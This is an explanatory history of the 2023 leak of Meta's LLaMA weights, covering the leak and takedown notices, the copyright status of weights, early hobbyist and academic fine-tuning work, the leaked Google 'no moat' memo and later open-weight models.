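# The LLaMA weights leak of March 2023 and the start of the open-weights era

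## What was LLaMA, and how did its weights get out?

LLaMA (Large Language Model Meta AI) is a family of four language models that Meta announced on 24 February 2023. Meta offered them only to approved researchers, but within about a week an anonymous user of the message board 4chan had posted a link that let anyone download them. By the end of March, hobbyists and university groups were building on LLaMA. Two US senators wrote to Mark Zuckerberg about the leak in June, and in July Meta released the successor, Llama 2, for nearly anyone to download. People often date the era of freely downloadable language models from this leak, although such models existed before it and some of Meta's scientists had wanted an open release from the start.

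### Weights and the kinds of openness

Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* explains that a trained language model comes as two files: a simple program that sets up the model's structure, and a much larger file of numbers called parameters or weights. Training produces the weights. A computer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the model repeatedly predicts the next one. When a prediction is wrong, the training program adjusts the weights slightly. An analysis by the California State Assembly gives a similar description. Nobody writes the weights by hand, which turned out to matter legally. Anyone who has the weights file can run the model on their own hardware, change it and copy it for others, and the developer cannot turn it off.

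LLaMA was a base model, which means Meta had trained it to continue text but, apart from one small experiment, not to answer requests. Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who helped spread the leaked files, told a reporter to think of it as autocomplete. In the interview transcript, which he posted as shawwn (2023), he advises typing "Simply put, the theory of relativity is" and letting the model finish, instead of asking it what the theory is.

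The developer of a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-3, keeps the weights on its own machines, and customers send in text through an app or a paid interface. Open weights are weights that anyone may download, even if the licence restricts how they are used. Open source, in the strict sense, also requires terms that let anyone use, study, change and share the model for any purpose. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition, does not accept a licence that excludes a field of use, according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), so a ban on commercial use is enough to disqualify a model. It is unsettled how a standard made for source code applies to weights, according to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026).

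Meta has used "open source" more loosely. When the Open Source Initiative accused it in October 2024 of "polluting" the term, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, replied that nobody has copyright in "these two English words" (Goldman, 2024, *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama*). When Meta first released LLaMA, it published the code that runs the models under an open-source licence but gave the weights only to approved applicants. The code was therefore already public, although press accounts sometimes say it was leaked.

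### What LLaMA added to the models already available

Several downloadable language models already existed, including GPT-NeoX-20B from the non-profit lab EleutherAI, BLOOM from a large international collaboration, and Meta's own OPT family. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) wrote in *LLaMA*, the paper that introduced the new models, that none of these could compete with the better closed models, and their figures support this. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects where random guessing scores about 25%, GPT-NeoX-20B scored 33.6% and the 30-billion-parameter OPT scored 26.1%. The smallest LLaMA, a third of the size of GPT-NeoX-20B, scored 35.1%, and the largest scored 63.4%.

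| Model | Parameters (billions) | Training tokens (trillions) | GPU-hours of training | MMLU score | Size at 2 bytes per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 6.7 | 1.0 | 82,432 | 35.1% | 13.4 GB |
| LLaMA-13B | 13.0 | 1.0 | 135,168 | 46.9% | 26.0 GB |
| LLaMA-33B | 32.5 | 1.4 | 530,432 | 57.8% | 65.0 GB |
| LLaMA-65B | 65.2 | 1.4 | 1,022,362 | 63.4% | 130.4 GB |

Meta's main claim was that the 13B model beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on most benchmarks. The margins were mostly small. LLaMA-13B scored higher than GPT-3 on five of the seven common-sense tests for which the paper gives both scores, and it led on MMLU by 46.9% to 43.9%. But it was less than a tenth of GPT-3's size and could run on a single graphics processor (GPU).

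LLaMA's approach was to train small models for much longer than usual. Hoffmann and colleagues had worked out in 2022 how to get the best model from a fixed training budget, and recommended about 200 billion tokens for a 10-billion-parameter model, or 20 per parameter. Touvron and colleagues were more concerned with the cost of running a model after training, so they trained their 7B model on a trillion tokens, about 150 per parameter, and it was still improving at the end. The smaller size also made leaked weights more practical to use at home. At 2 bytes per parameter, LLaMA-13B takes up 26 GB, while GPT-3, which has similar scores, would take up 350 GB.

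These were Meta's own tests, and the 65B model still trailed the best closed models on MMLU, where Google's PaLM scored 69.3%. Most of the first outsiders to try the leaked files thought the output was poor. Presser blamed the default settings in Meta's code, which, among other things, did nothing to stop the model from repeating itself. After changing them, he judged LLaMA very close to GPT-3, though this was an impression from a few hours of Star Trek prompts.

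Few outsiders could have afforded to train LLaMA themselves. The four training runs took about 1.77 million GPU-hours in total, which would cost roughly $3.5 million at the $2 or so an hour that Presser quoted for renting an A100, the chip Meta used. Touvron and colleagues estimated that the whole development took 2,048 of these chips for about five months, which would cost nearer $15 million at the same rate.

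A few days after the leak, The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* predicted that text generators would develop as image generators had. OpenAI had offered DALL-E 2 only through a closed interface. Then a rival, Stable Diffusion, was released as a download, and many applications and improvements followed.

### Why Meta kept the weights back

In November 2022, three months before LLaMA, Meta released Galactica, a model trained on scientific texts, with a public demo. Scientists soon got it to cite papers that did not exist and, in Goldman's account, praise the benefits of eating crushed glass. Meta took the demo down after three days of criticism. Twelve days later OpenAI released ChatGPT, which also made things up but went viral. When someone asked why LLaMA was not open to all, Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, answered on X that the last time Meta did that,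 "people threw vitriol at our face".

The New York Times (2023) gives a fuller account, much of it from unnamed insiders. About six weeks after ChatGPT appeared, LeCun warned Zuckerberg over lunch that Meta had to match OpenAI's technology. He had long argued that if Meta published its code, outside researchers and developers would improve it faster than Meta could alone, helping the company catch up. His scientists in Paris had a model called Genesis nearly ready and wanted to release it openly. The legal and policy teams objected. They reminded Zuckerberg of the years of trouble over hate speech and misinformation on Meta's platforms and the scrutiny from Congress after the 2016 election, and warned that Meta would be blamed if people with bad intentions got a powerful model. Jennifer Newstead, the chief legal officer, added that openness could attract regulators who were already targeting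 the company.

Zuckerberg wanted something out fast. Genesis became LLaMA, and the way it was released looks like a compromise between LeCun's position and the lawyers'. According to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, Meta promised to grant access case by case to academics, people in government and civil society, and industry research laboratories. Meta said it chose a licence that allowed research but not commercial use partly to prevent misuse.

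The New York Times reports that 4,000 outside researchers got the models, out of more than 100,000 requests. If both figures cover the same period, Meta approved about one request in 25. Even so, 4,000 people was a very large group to trust with a file that anyone could copy. Clegg later told Goldman that the attempt to restrict access to LLaMA "felt a bit like Swiss cheese".

### The leak

According to Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan*, the most detailed report of the first post, a user called "llamanon" posted a torrent on 4chan's technology board at about 9:45 pm Indian time on Thursday 2 March. The post appeared in a running thread where people tried out chatbots for role-play. A torrent lets people fetch a large file in pieces from one another's computers, so there is no central copy to remove. The Verge dates the post to 3 March. Time zones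 do not explain the difference, since it was still 2 March in Europe and America. The Verge may have meant the day the link began to spread.

Someone then submitted the link to Meta's own LLaMA page on GitHub, a code-sharing site, in a pull request (a proposed change to a project's files) titled "save bandwidth by using a torrent to distribute more efficiently". The torrent link appeared next to a link to the Google form Meta made people use to apply for access, apparently as a joke about the form.

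The leaker had also mistakenly included in the torrent a file containing their download link from Meta. Presser found the torrent slow, looked through the files that had already arrived, and discovered the link. It still worked, and it downloaded the weights directly from Meta's servers at 220 megabytes a second. Presser announced it on Twitter, and for about two hours it was the fastest way to get the model.

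Then the link went dead, which Presser logged at 2:43 am Central time on *llama-dl*, the GitHub page he had set up for the download. By 3:58 am he had copied everything to a Cloudflare storage service that doesn't charge for outgoing data and had pointed his download script at the copy. His announcement passed 140,000 views, and he assumed that thousands of people had used the copy. It made the download quicker and easier, but he did not think it changed who could eventually get LLaMA, because determined people could already use the torrent.

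On a later version of the page, Presser, under the account name shawwn, gives the size of the full download as 235,164,838,073 bytes. The LLaMA paper lists four models with 6.7, 13.0, 32.5 and 65.2 billion parameters, 117.4 billion in all, which should take up 234.8 GB at 2 bytes each. The two figures differ by less than 0.2%, about what one would expect from rounded parameter counts and a few small supporting files. Presser downloaded all four models, though Analytics India Magazine mentions only the 7B and 65B models in its account of the first post.

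The files were almost certainly real. Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine-learning engineer, told The Verge that he had compared the leaked version with the one Meta distributed and that they matched. Presser's experience also suggests this, since the link in the torrent led to Meta's servers and his torrent program accepted the files from his script as identical to those in the torrent.

None of the March reports identified llamanon, and nine months later The New York Times still wrote only of "someone". Analytics India Magazine reported that the leaker had left in the files a unique identifier meant to help Meta trace leaks, which may be the same thing as Presser's link. Presser doubted that the leaker worked at Meta. He supposed that the company had generated a separate link for each approved applicant, in which case it could identify the leaker by looking up the link in the torrent. If Meta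 did so, it didn't make the answer public, and it refused to discuss the origin of the leak with The Verge.

Presser defended what he had done, writing that individual hackers should be able to experiment with the tools that professionals have, and that the alarm over GPT-2 in 2019 had proved unfounded. Stella Biderman, the director of EleutherAI, which develops open models, told The Verge that if people do not respect good-faith attempts to share technology with researchers, others will find it harder to release anything.

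### The takedown notices and the copyright question

Meta did not deny the leak. A spokesperson told Vice that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and that the company stood by its way of releasing models. *Runaway LLaMA* reported that Meta was meanwhile filing takedown requests for copies that users had put on GitHub and on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Hugging Face complied with requests dated 6 March, and its chief executive, Clément Delangue, cautioned users against uploading the weights.

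On 20 March Meta (2023) sent GitHub a notice under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the US law that lets a copyright owner demand that a website remove infringing material. Meta named only Presser's repository but alleged that all or most of its forks (copies made by other users) infringed to the same extent. Because there were more than a hundred forks, GitHub applied the notice to the entire network of 403 repositories.

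Presser's repository held a short script and some instructions, while the weights were on Cloudflare's servers. Meta did not specify which part of LLaMA it claimed copyright in, and identified the work only by the model's name and a link to the announcement. The code was already free to copy, so the claim must have rested on the weights. According to Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*, which summarises reporting by Business Insider, the affected user filed a counter-notice arguing that the material did not qualify for copyright, and GitHub restored it. To keep the material down after the counter-notice, Meta would have had to sue. It apparently dropped the matter, so no court decided whether it owned LLaMA's weights.

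Meta had few other legal claims against people who downloaded the weights from a torrent. The licence bound only the researchers who had accepted it, presumably including llamanon. Trade-secret law protects only information that is not generally known, and it is hard to argue that a file on BitTorrent meets that condition.

The case against copyright in model weights rests on two features of US law. First, copyright requires a human author, and Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that weights probably lack one, because developers gather data and run the training until the model behaves as they want but do not write the numbers. Second, the statute excludes any procedure, process, system or method of operation, and weights are entirely functional. One objection is that compiled programs are also strings of functional numbers,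 and copyright covers them. Henderson and Lemley concede that people who download weights copy them verbatim, but deny that this is like copying a whole program in object code, the machine-readable form. The difference is presumably that a programmer wrote the source code from which the object code was compiled.

The human-author rule has since become firmer. Ham records in a blog post that the Supreme Court declined to hear *Thaler v. Perlmutter* on 2 March 2026. That left in place a ruling that a work without a human author gets no copyright. Meta's position differs from Thaler's, because he had named an AI system as the sole author of a picture, while Meta could name a team of engineers.

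The work those engineers did is the best argument on the other side. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) leaves open whether choosing the data, algorithms and parameters makes someone the author of the weights. Touvron and colleagues made considerable choices for LLaMA. They combined seven sources, from web pages (82% of the mixture) to scientific papers (2.5%), filtered several of them and decided how often to repeat each. But such choices seem a stronger basis for copyright in the dataset than in the billions of numbers the optimiser produced from it.

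*Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* also raises an awkward possibility for Meta. If weights are a compressed version of the training texts, copyright may well apply to them but belong to the people who wrote those texts. LLaMA's training data included Books3, a collection of books that Presser had put together. In July 2023 Richard Kadrey, Sarah Silverman and Christopher Golden sued Meta over the use of their books. The court rejected their claim that LLaMA was itself an infringing work, a ruling that Meta's law firm, Cooley (2023), announced that December. In June 2025 the court also granted Meta summary judgment on its use of the books for training. Neither decision settled whether Meta has rights of its own in the weights.

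European law is no clearer. The French intellectual-property firm Dreyfus (2026) knows of no decision that recognises copyright in a trained model as such. The EU gives database makers a separate right, and Wolters Kluwer asks whether it might cover weights. Dreyfus thinks it generally does not, because a model is not a collection of data that anyone can look up item by item.

The law firm Sidley Austin, in the US chapter of Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), considers model weights unlikely to qualify for copyright and reports that, as of mid-2026, no US decision had squarely settled the question. The Copyright Office has published reports on digital replicas, AI output and the use of protected works in training, but Sidley Austin cites no official position on who, if anyone, owns the weights. Developers rely on secrecy and contracts instead of copyright.

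*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* reports that 61.4% of 500 leading models carry permissive open-source licences, which are fundamentally copyright licences. If weights are not protected by copyright, a developer who wants to enforce those terms against someone who only downloaded the file would have to show that a contract exists.

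## What did people build on LLaMA, and how good was it?

LLaMA's weights needed more work before they could make a useful chatbot. Even the smallest model took up 13.4 GB, more memory than most laptops could spare, and all four models continued text instead of answering questions. Within two weeks of the leak, people had got round both problems with three techniques. Quantisation shrinks a model to fit on ordinary hardware, instruction tuning trains it to answer questions, and LoRA reduces the computing resources needed for that training enough to do it on a gaming graphics card. All three were older than LLaMA, but hobbyists had lacked a good small model to use them on.

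### Running LLaMA on a laptop

Quantisation means storing each weight in fewer bits. Meta distributed LLaMA at 16 bits, or 2 bytes, per weight. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so the quantisation program divides the weights into small blocks, picks a scale for each block and rounds every weight to the nearest of 16 levels. At half a byte each, the 7B model's 6.7 billion weights need about 3.4 GB and the 65B model's 65.2 billion need about 33 GB. The scales take some extra room, and the finished files are 3.9 GB and 38.5 GB, according to llama.cpp's *quantize*, the guide to the program that most hobbyists used.

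Georgi Gerganov, a Bulgarian programmer, released *llama.cpp* on 10 March 2023, eight days after the post on 4chan. He wanted to run LLaMA on a MacBook, using the main processor instead of a separate graphics chip. He wrote in the instructions that he had "hacked" the program together in an evening and had no idea if it worked correctly. At first it handled only the 7B model, and its text usually became incoherent after 30 or 40 tokens. But it produced about 18 tokens a second, faster than most people read. He could work so quickly partly because he had started the underlying library, GGML, the previous September, and had already written a similar program for Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model.

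Two days later a user was loading the 65B model, for which the program set aside about 41 GB of memory. By 13 March people were running the 7B model on a phone and on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer the size of a bank card, though "glacially slowly" (Willison, 2023, *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*).

Gerganov did not yet know how much the rounding degraded the model's output. The llama.cpp project later measured this with perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts real text (lower is better). Going from 16 bits to 4 raised the 7B model's perplexity from 5.91 to 6.16 and the 13B model's from 5.25 to 5.39. The 13B model at 4 bits therefore predicted text better than the 7B model at 16 bits, in roughly half the space, so it made sense for people with limited memory to use the largest model that would fit after quantisation.

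### Alpaca and instruction tuning

Willison, a programmer who tried the new tools as they came out, called LLaMA's lack of training in following instructions "an enormous usability problem". The remedy is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. In instruction tuning, the examples are requests paired with good answers, and with enough of them the model learns to answer requests.

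Paying people to write good answers is expensive, so Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford University, in *Alpaca*, had another model write them. They used text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had already tuned to follow instructions, and adapted an existing method called Self-Instruct. They started with 175 requests that people had written, each with an answer. Each prompt gave the OpenAI model some rules (vary the verbs, keep the answer under 100 words) and three examples picked at random from the 175, then asked it to continue the list up to 20. Repeating this produced 52,000 different examples for less than $500.

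The Stanford group then fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the 52,000 examples for three hours on eight A100 chips, which cost less than $100. That is 24 GPU-hours, while Meta had used 82,432 to train the base model. Almost everything Alpaca could do therefore came from Meta's training, plus whatever the examples carried over from OpenAI.

Taori and colleagues announced Alpaca on 13 March and allowed only academic use. They gave three reasons: LLaMA's licence ruled out commercial use, OpenAI's terms forbade using its output to develop competing models, and they had not built adequate safety measures.

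### LoRA and training at home

Ordinary fine-tuning changes every weight, and the training program has to hold several extra numbers in memory for each weight it changes. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, a paper from Microsoft, proposed leaving the original weights alone and training a small add-on. A language model consists largely of big tables of numbers, or matrices. For a matrix W, LoRA (low-rank adaptation) uses

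W + BA

where W stays frozen and only B and A change. The attention matrices of LLaMA-7B have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, so each has 16.8 million entries. B has 4,096 rows but only a few columns, and A has the same few rows and 4,096 columns. That small number is the rank. At rank 8, B and A have 32,768 entries each, or 65,536 together, about 0.4% of the entries in W.

Multiplying B by A still gives a full 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, so the add-on can alter every entry of W, but only in a simple pattern. Hu and colleagues guessed that such changes are enough to adapt a model to a new task. In their tests on models including GPT-2 and GPT-3, LoRA did as well as full fine-tuning or better. For GPT-3, it cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 TB to 350 GB. B starts at zero, so training begins with the original model. After training, the user can add BA into W so that the model runs no slower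 than before.

A developer with the username tloen started applying this to LLaMA on the day Stanford announced Alpaca. *Alpaca-LoRA* (2023) repeated Stanford's training in under five hours on one RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, and the developer judged the results comparable, "though possibly with more minor mistakes". The add-on that tloen trained on 26 March used rank 16 on four matrices in each of the model's 32 layers, according to the settings preserved in Ecosyste.ms' *Alpaca-LoRA*. That makes 16.8 million numbers, as many as in one of the original matrices. At 2 bytes each, they take up about 34 MB, small enough to email in two or three pieces.

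### Vicuna, Koala and others

Alpaca's examples were single questions with short answers. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) used about 70,000 real conversations from ShareGPT, a website where people posted their chats with ChatGPT. A group of students and academics from Berkeley and several other universities released it on 30 March. They trained the model to predict only the chatbot's side of each conversation, and raised the maximum text length from Alpaca's 512 tokens to 2,048. Training the 13B version took a day on eight A100s, and they kept the cost to about $300 by renting spare cloud capacity that the provider could take back at any moment.

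*Koala* (Geng, Gudibande and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar model from another Berkeley group. The group mixed ShareGPT conversations with public data sets, including human ratings of chatbot answers, and trained LLaMA-13B on them in six hours for under $100. A version trained only on ChatGPT's answers did slightly better than the one trained on all the data, though the difference may not have been significant. The company Nomic AI trained GPT4All on answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo. For Open Assistant, the German non-profit LAION asked volunteers to write the questions and answers, which was slower but avoided depending on OpenAI.

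### The first measurements

Five of Alpaca's student authors compared its answers with those of text-davinci-003 without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. Taori and colleagues were surprised, and admitted that the test was limited in scale and diversity. With 179 comparisons, chance alone could shift the result by about seven percentage points either way. The requests were also for things like emails and social media posts, where a fluent answer is usually a good one. When the group tried factual questions, Alpaca wrongly gave Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, and it seemed to make things up more often than text-davinci-003.

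LMSYS announced that Vicuna had more than "90%* quality" of ChatGPT, with the asterisk marking a note that the figure came from "a fun and non-scientific evaluation". The group had GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, write questions in eight categories, and chose ten from each. GPT-4 then scored the answers in pairs, each out of 10. Over the 80 questions, Vicuna got 638 points, 92% of ChatGPT's 693.

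This percentage makes Vicuna look closer to ChatGPT than it was. When GPT-4 compared Vicuna with the original LLaMA-13B, which had not been trained to answer questions, LLaMA still got 513 points to Vicuna's 694, or 74% as many. If a model that barely answers can score that high, the scale leaves little room to separate good models. GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answer at least as good as ChatGPT's on 45% of the questions, a figure that is easier to interpret. LMSYS also noticed that GPT-4 was poor at judging code and mathematics, where Vicuna was weak too.

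The group then tested whether a model can stand in for human judges. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that strong models agreed with people's preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with each other. That supports using GPT-4 to predict which answer people will like, but it is weaker evidence that GPT-4 can tell which answer is right. *JudgeBench* (2024) gave judges pairs of answers, one correct and one incorrect. A judge built on the later GPT-4o picked the correct answer 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

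About 100 paid human raters compared Koala's answers with ChatGPT's on 180 real user questions, and judged Koala's to be as good as ChatGPT's or better in over half the cases. Geng and colleagues left out questions about code because the raters could not check the answers reliably. They also noticed that Koala made false statements very confidently, and suggested that small models might learn the confident style of large ones before their accuracy.

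### What imitation copied

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested that suspicion seven weeks after Koala came out. All five people who wrote the Koala post worked on the paper. The team trained models on ChatGPT's output, varying the base model (GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B) and the amount of data (from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens). Most of the data was a broad mixture of ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online. A second, narrow set had 6,000 short factual questions and answers that ChatGPT had written in the style of Natural Questions, a standard test of general knowledge.

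About 70 paid raters compared the models with ChatGPT on 255 prompts, and rated around 70% of the best model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. GPT-4 as a judge showed the same trends. By the standards of the spring of 2023 this was a triumph. Then the researchers ran tests with right answers, covering general knowledge, exam questions and programming, and training on the broad mixture had produced no improvement on any of them. On Natural Questions the models got worse:

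| Training | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17% | 20% |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10% | 15% |
| Narrow factual questions | 22% | 27% |

The narrow training closed almost two-thirds of the gap between the 13B model and ChatGPT, which scored 31%. It also raised the 13B model's score above the 23.8% that Touvron and colleagues had reported for the untuned 65B model. Imitation could therefore transfer a particular skill when the examples were about that skill, but training on a general collection of chats did not make LLaMA as capable as ChatGPT overall.

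The imitation model did copy ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, plain LLaMA also used a list 13% of the time. After training on 150 million tokens, it did so 81% of the time, close to the 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, both models explained a technical point with an opening paragraph, a list of differences and a summary, but the imitation model's explanation was entirely wrong. A rater who did not know the subject would have had trouble telling the two answers apart.

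The models did follow instructions much better than plain LLaMA, and they produced less toxic text because they had learned to decline the kinds of requests that ChatGPT declined. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that imitation is a good way to avoid paying people to write examples if the base model is already strong, but that it doesn't make up for a weak one. Moving to a larger base model helped far more than adding data. This largely reversed what the same researchers had suggested in the Koala post in April, that better data sets might do more than larger models. Their conclusion also went against a leaked Google memo from early May, which had cited these chatbots as evidence that open models were catching up.

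The study has limits, some of which the researchers acknowledged. ChatGPT might have seen the test questions in training, which would exaggerate the gap. The researchers tried only simple ways of collecting data and plain fine-tuning on ChatGPT's answers. They also thought that matching ChatGPT broadly would take a far larger and more varied data set, and weren't sure that anyone could build one or that it would be worth the effort.

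Later work suggests that this part of their argument was too pessimistic. In June 2023 Microsoft researchers trained LLaMA-13B on millions of ChatGPT and GPT-4 answers that explained their reasoning step by step. The resulting model, Orca, scored more than twice as high on a set of hard reasoning problems as Vicuna-13B, which had the same base model. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned small Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions from its reasoning model R1, which greatly improved their mathematics and programming. These results are more consistent with the table above than the paper's title is. Both projects used a great many examples, mostly about reasoning, and DeepSeek also started from much stronger base models than LLaMA. The small models still performed worse than the models whose answers they were trained on.

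### With and without Meta's permission

The university groups probably did not need the leak, since Meta was offering LLaMA to academics. None of the three groups described how it had got the weights, but they all acted like licence holders. Taori and colleagues thanked Meta for releasing the models and asked it for guidance before publishing Alpaca's weights. The Vicuna and Koala groups made their demos subject to LLaMA's licence.

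That licence is also why the groups published weight differences instead of complete models. A fully fine-tuned model contains all of LLaMA in slightly altered form, so posting it would in effect hand out Meta's weights. The groups instead subtracted Meta's value for each weight from their own. Only someone who has LLaMA can recover the chatbot, by adding the two files together. FastChat, the software project behind Vicuna, said it did this "to comply with the LLaMA model license". Stanford did the same for Alpaca, and the Berkeley group for Koala. A LoRA add-on serves the same purpose, since it contains none of Meta's numbers, and it is hundreds of times smaller.

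This would have kept the chatbots among approved researchers if LLaMA had been available only from Meta, but a leaked version was "in wide circulation", according to the European Open Source AI Index's entry on Koala. One project built on Vicuna told users to get LLaMA by following Hugging Face's instructions "or from the Internet". In *koala 7B HF*, a hobbyist called TheBloke posted the complete model for anyone to download, along with the commands for combining Koala's difference with a copy of LLaMA-7B that another user had put on Hugging Face. The Alpaca-LoRA code also fetched LLaMA from a third party's Hugging Face account. The developer's to-do list for *Alpaca-LoRA* included "Better disclaimers about why using LLaMA without permission is very bad!"

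Without the leak, Alpaca, Vicuna and Koala would probably still have existed, with online demos that anyone could try. The 4,000 or so researchers whom Meta had approved could have downloaded the weight differences and rebuilt the models. Gerganov could have written llama.cpp if he had access, and he told users in his instructions to obtain the weights themselves. But most of the people who ran LLaMA on their own laptops that March, or trained add-ons for it at home, had no approved way to get it. The leak gave them the base model, which they needed to use what the universities published. Meta released Llama 2 that July under a new licence, so developers no longer had to publish weight differences. LMSYS's *vicuna 7b v1.5*, for example, is a complete model built on Llama 2 under that licence.

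## What did the leaked Google memo claim, and was it right?

In April 2023 Luke Sernau, a senior software engineer at Google, wrote an internal document titled "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI". A moat is a lasting advantage that keeps competitors from taking a company's customers. Sernau argued that the hobbyists and university groups building on LLaMA would beat both Google and OpenAI. Open models have since stayed within months of the best closed ones, as he expected. But he was wrong about who would build them and how, and customers now pay far more for closed models than they did in 2023.

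### How the memo became public

Sernau posted the memo on an internal Google system in early April, and people shared it thousands of times over the next few weeks, according to Love, Metz and Alba (2023), the Bloomberg reporters who identified him. Someone then put it on a public Discord server, and the newsletter SemiAnalysis published it on 4 May. Patel and Ahmad (2023), in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, wrote that they had verified the document and had changed only the formatting and removed links to internal web pages. They also said that they and the other researchers they had asked disagreed with it. The memo ends with a timeline that runs to 15 April, so Sernau may have added to it after he first posted it.

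Willison (2023), in *Leaked Google document*, called the memo the most interesting thing he had read about language models in a while. According to Daniel (2023), in *A senior Google engineer just referenced Warren Buffett’s decades-old economic moat theory*, neither Sernau nor Google's parent company answered questions from Fortune. In July 2023, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in an interview that he thought the memo was real. According to Roth, in *That Google memo about having ‘no moat’ in AI was real*, he had not read it in detail but disagreed with its conclusions, and he expected Google's researchers to produce the next breakthroughs.

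### Sernau's argument

Sernau started with the cost of fine-tuning. Training a small add-on to a model with LoRA cost about $100, and he wrote that experimenting now took only "one person, an evening, and a beefy laptop". He said outsiders were doing things with 13-billion-parameter models that Google struggled to do with 540 billion parameters and $10 million.

He then argued that these cheap improvements accumulate. One person can train a model to follow instructions, and others can add dialogue or the use of tools on top. People can apply several add-ons to the same weight matrix W:

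W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₃A₃ + …

The rank of the total change can be as high as the sum of the add-ons' ranks. For one of LLaMA-7B's 4,096 by 4,096 matrices, 256 add-ons of rank 16 could in principle produce any change. Training a new giant model from scratch discards such improvements. Sernau therefore expected people who improved small models every day to overtake companies that occasionally trained huge ones. He advised Google to take models under 20 billion parameters more seriously, and thought that small, carefully chosen data sets could replace much larger ones.

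This part of the argument has a gap, because an add-on works only with the base model it was trained for. Hobbyists also lose their improvements when they move to a better base model, and they still need somebody to pay for the next base model.

The business argument followed from the technical one. Sernau expected that customers wouldn't pay for a restricted model if a free one was about as good. Secrecy couldn't protect Google, because its researchers regularly left for competitors. LLaMA's licence didn't help either, since nobody was likely to prosecute individuals for using the weights at home.

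Sernau saw Meta as "the one clear winner". Outsiders were improving models built on Meta's architecture, so Meta could put their work into its own products without paying for it. Google already benefited in this way from Chrome and Android. Sernau wanted it to publish the weights of some small language models too, even though it would lose some control over how people used them.

### The evidence he had

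Sernau's main chart came from LMSYS's announcement of Vicuna. GPT-4 had graded the chatbots' answers, and LLaMA-13B got 68% of ChatGPT's score, Alpaca-13B 76% and Vicuna-13B 92%, just below Google's chatbot, Bard, at 93%. Sernau added labels saying that Alpaca came two weeks after LLaMA and Vicuna one week after Alpaca. The second label is wrong because he dated Vicuna to 19 March, although the announcement he linked to came out on 30 March, 17 days after Alpaca. He also dated Gerganov's laptop version of LLaMA to 18 March, eight days too late.

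The scores themselves were a bigger problem. Sernau called the evaluation method "suspect" but still wrote that the best open models were "largely indistinguishable from ChatGPT". Three weeks after the memo leaked, Gudibande and colleagues reported that open models trained to imitate ChatGPT had mostly copied its style. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous answers, the August 2023 version of Vicuna-13B has a rating of 1,145 and GPT-4 has 1,275, according to a table from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. With that difference, people would prefer GPT-4's answer about 68% of the time.

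Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) reran models from that period on four tests of mathematics, programming and knowledge for *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, also published in SemiAnalysis. Llama 2 70B, which came out after the memo and was five times the size of Vicuna, scored 39.9. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, scored 75.7.

### Open models after LLaMA

Sernau expected open models with proper licences to replace the leaked one, and they soon did. In April 2023 the company Together and several research groups published RedPajama, a data set of 1.2 trillion tokens that followed the recipe in Meta's LLaMA paper. The American start-up MosaicML then released MPT, and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon. Both developers had trained their models from scratch, and businesses could use them.

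Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one index, on which GPT-5 scores 150. The table gives index scores for some of the open models that followed, with two closed models for comparison.

| Model | Developer | Released | Licence | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI, US | March 2023 | Closed | 126.0 |
| Falcon-40B | Technology Innovation Institute, UAE | May 2023 | Unrestricted | 103.5 |
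| MPT-30B | MosaicML, US | June 2023 | Unrestricted | 99.9 |
| Llama 2-70B | Meta, US | July 2023 | Restricted | 113.1 |
| Mistral 7B | Mistral AI, France | September 2023 | Unrestricted | 111.4 |
| Qwen-14B | Alibaba, China | September 2023 | Restricted | 112.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek, China | December 2024 | Restricted | 133.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot, China | April 2026 | Unrestricted | 151.6 |
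| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI, US | April 2026 | Closed | 159.4 |

Mistral 7B almost matched Llama 2-70B with a tenth of the parameters. Two of the LLaMA paper's authors, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, had left Meta to help found Mistral, which fits Sernau's point that departing staff take secrets with them.

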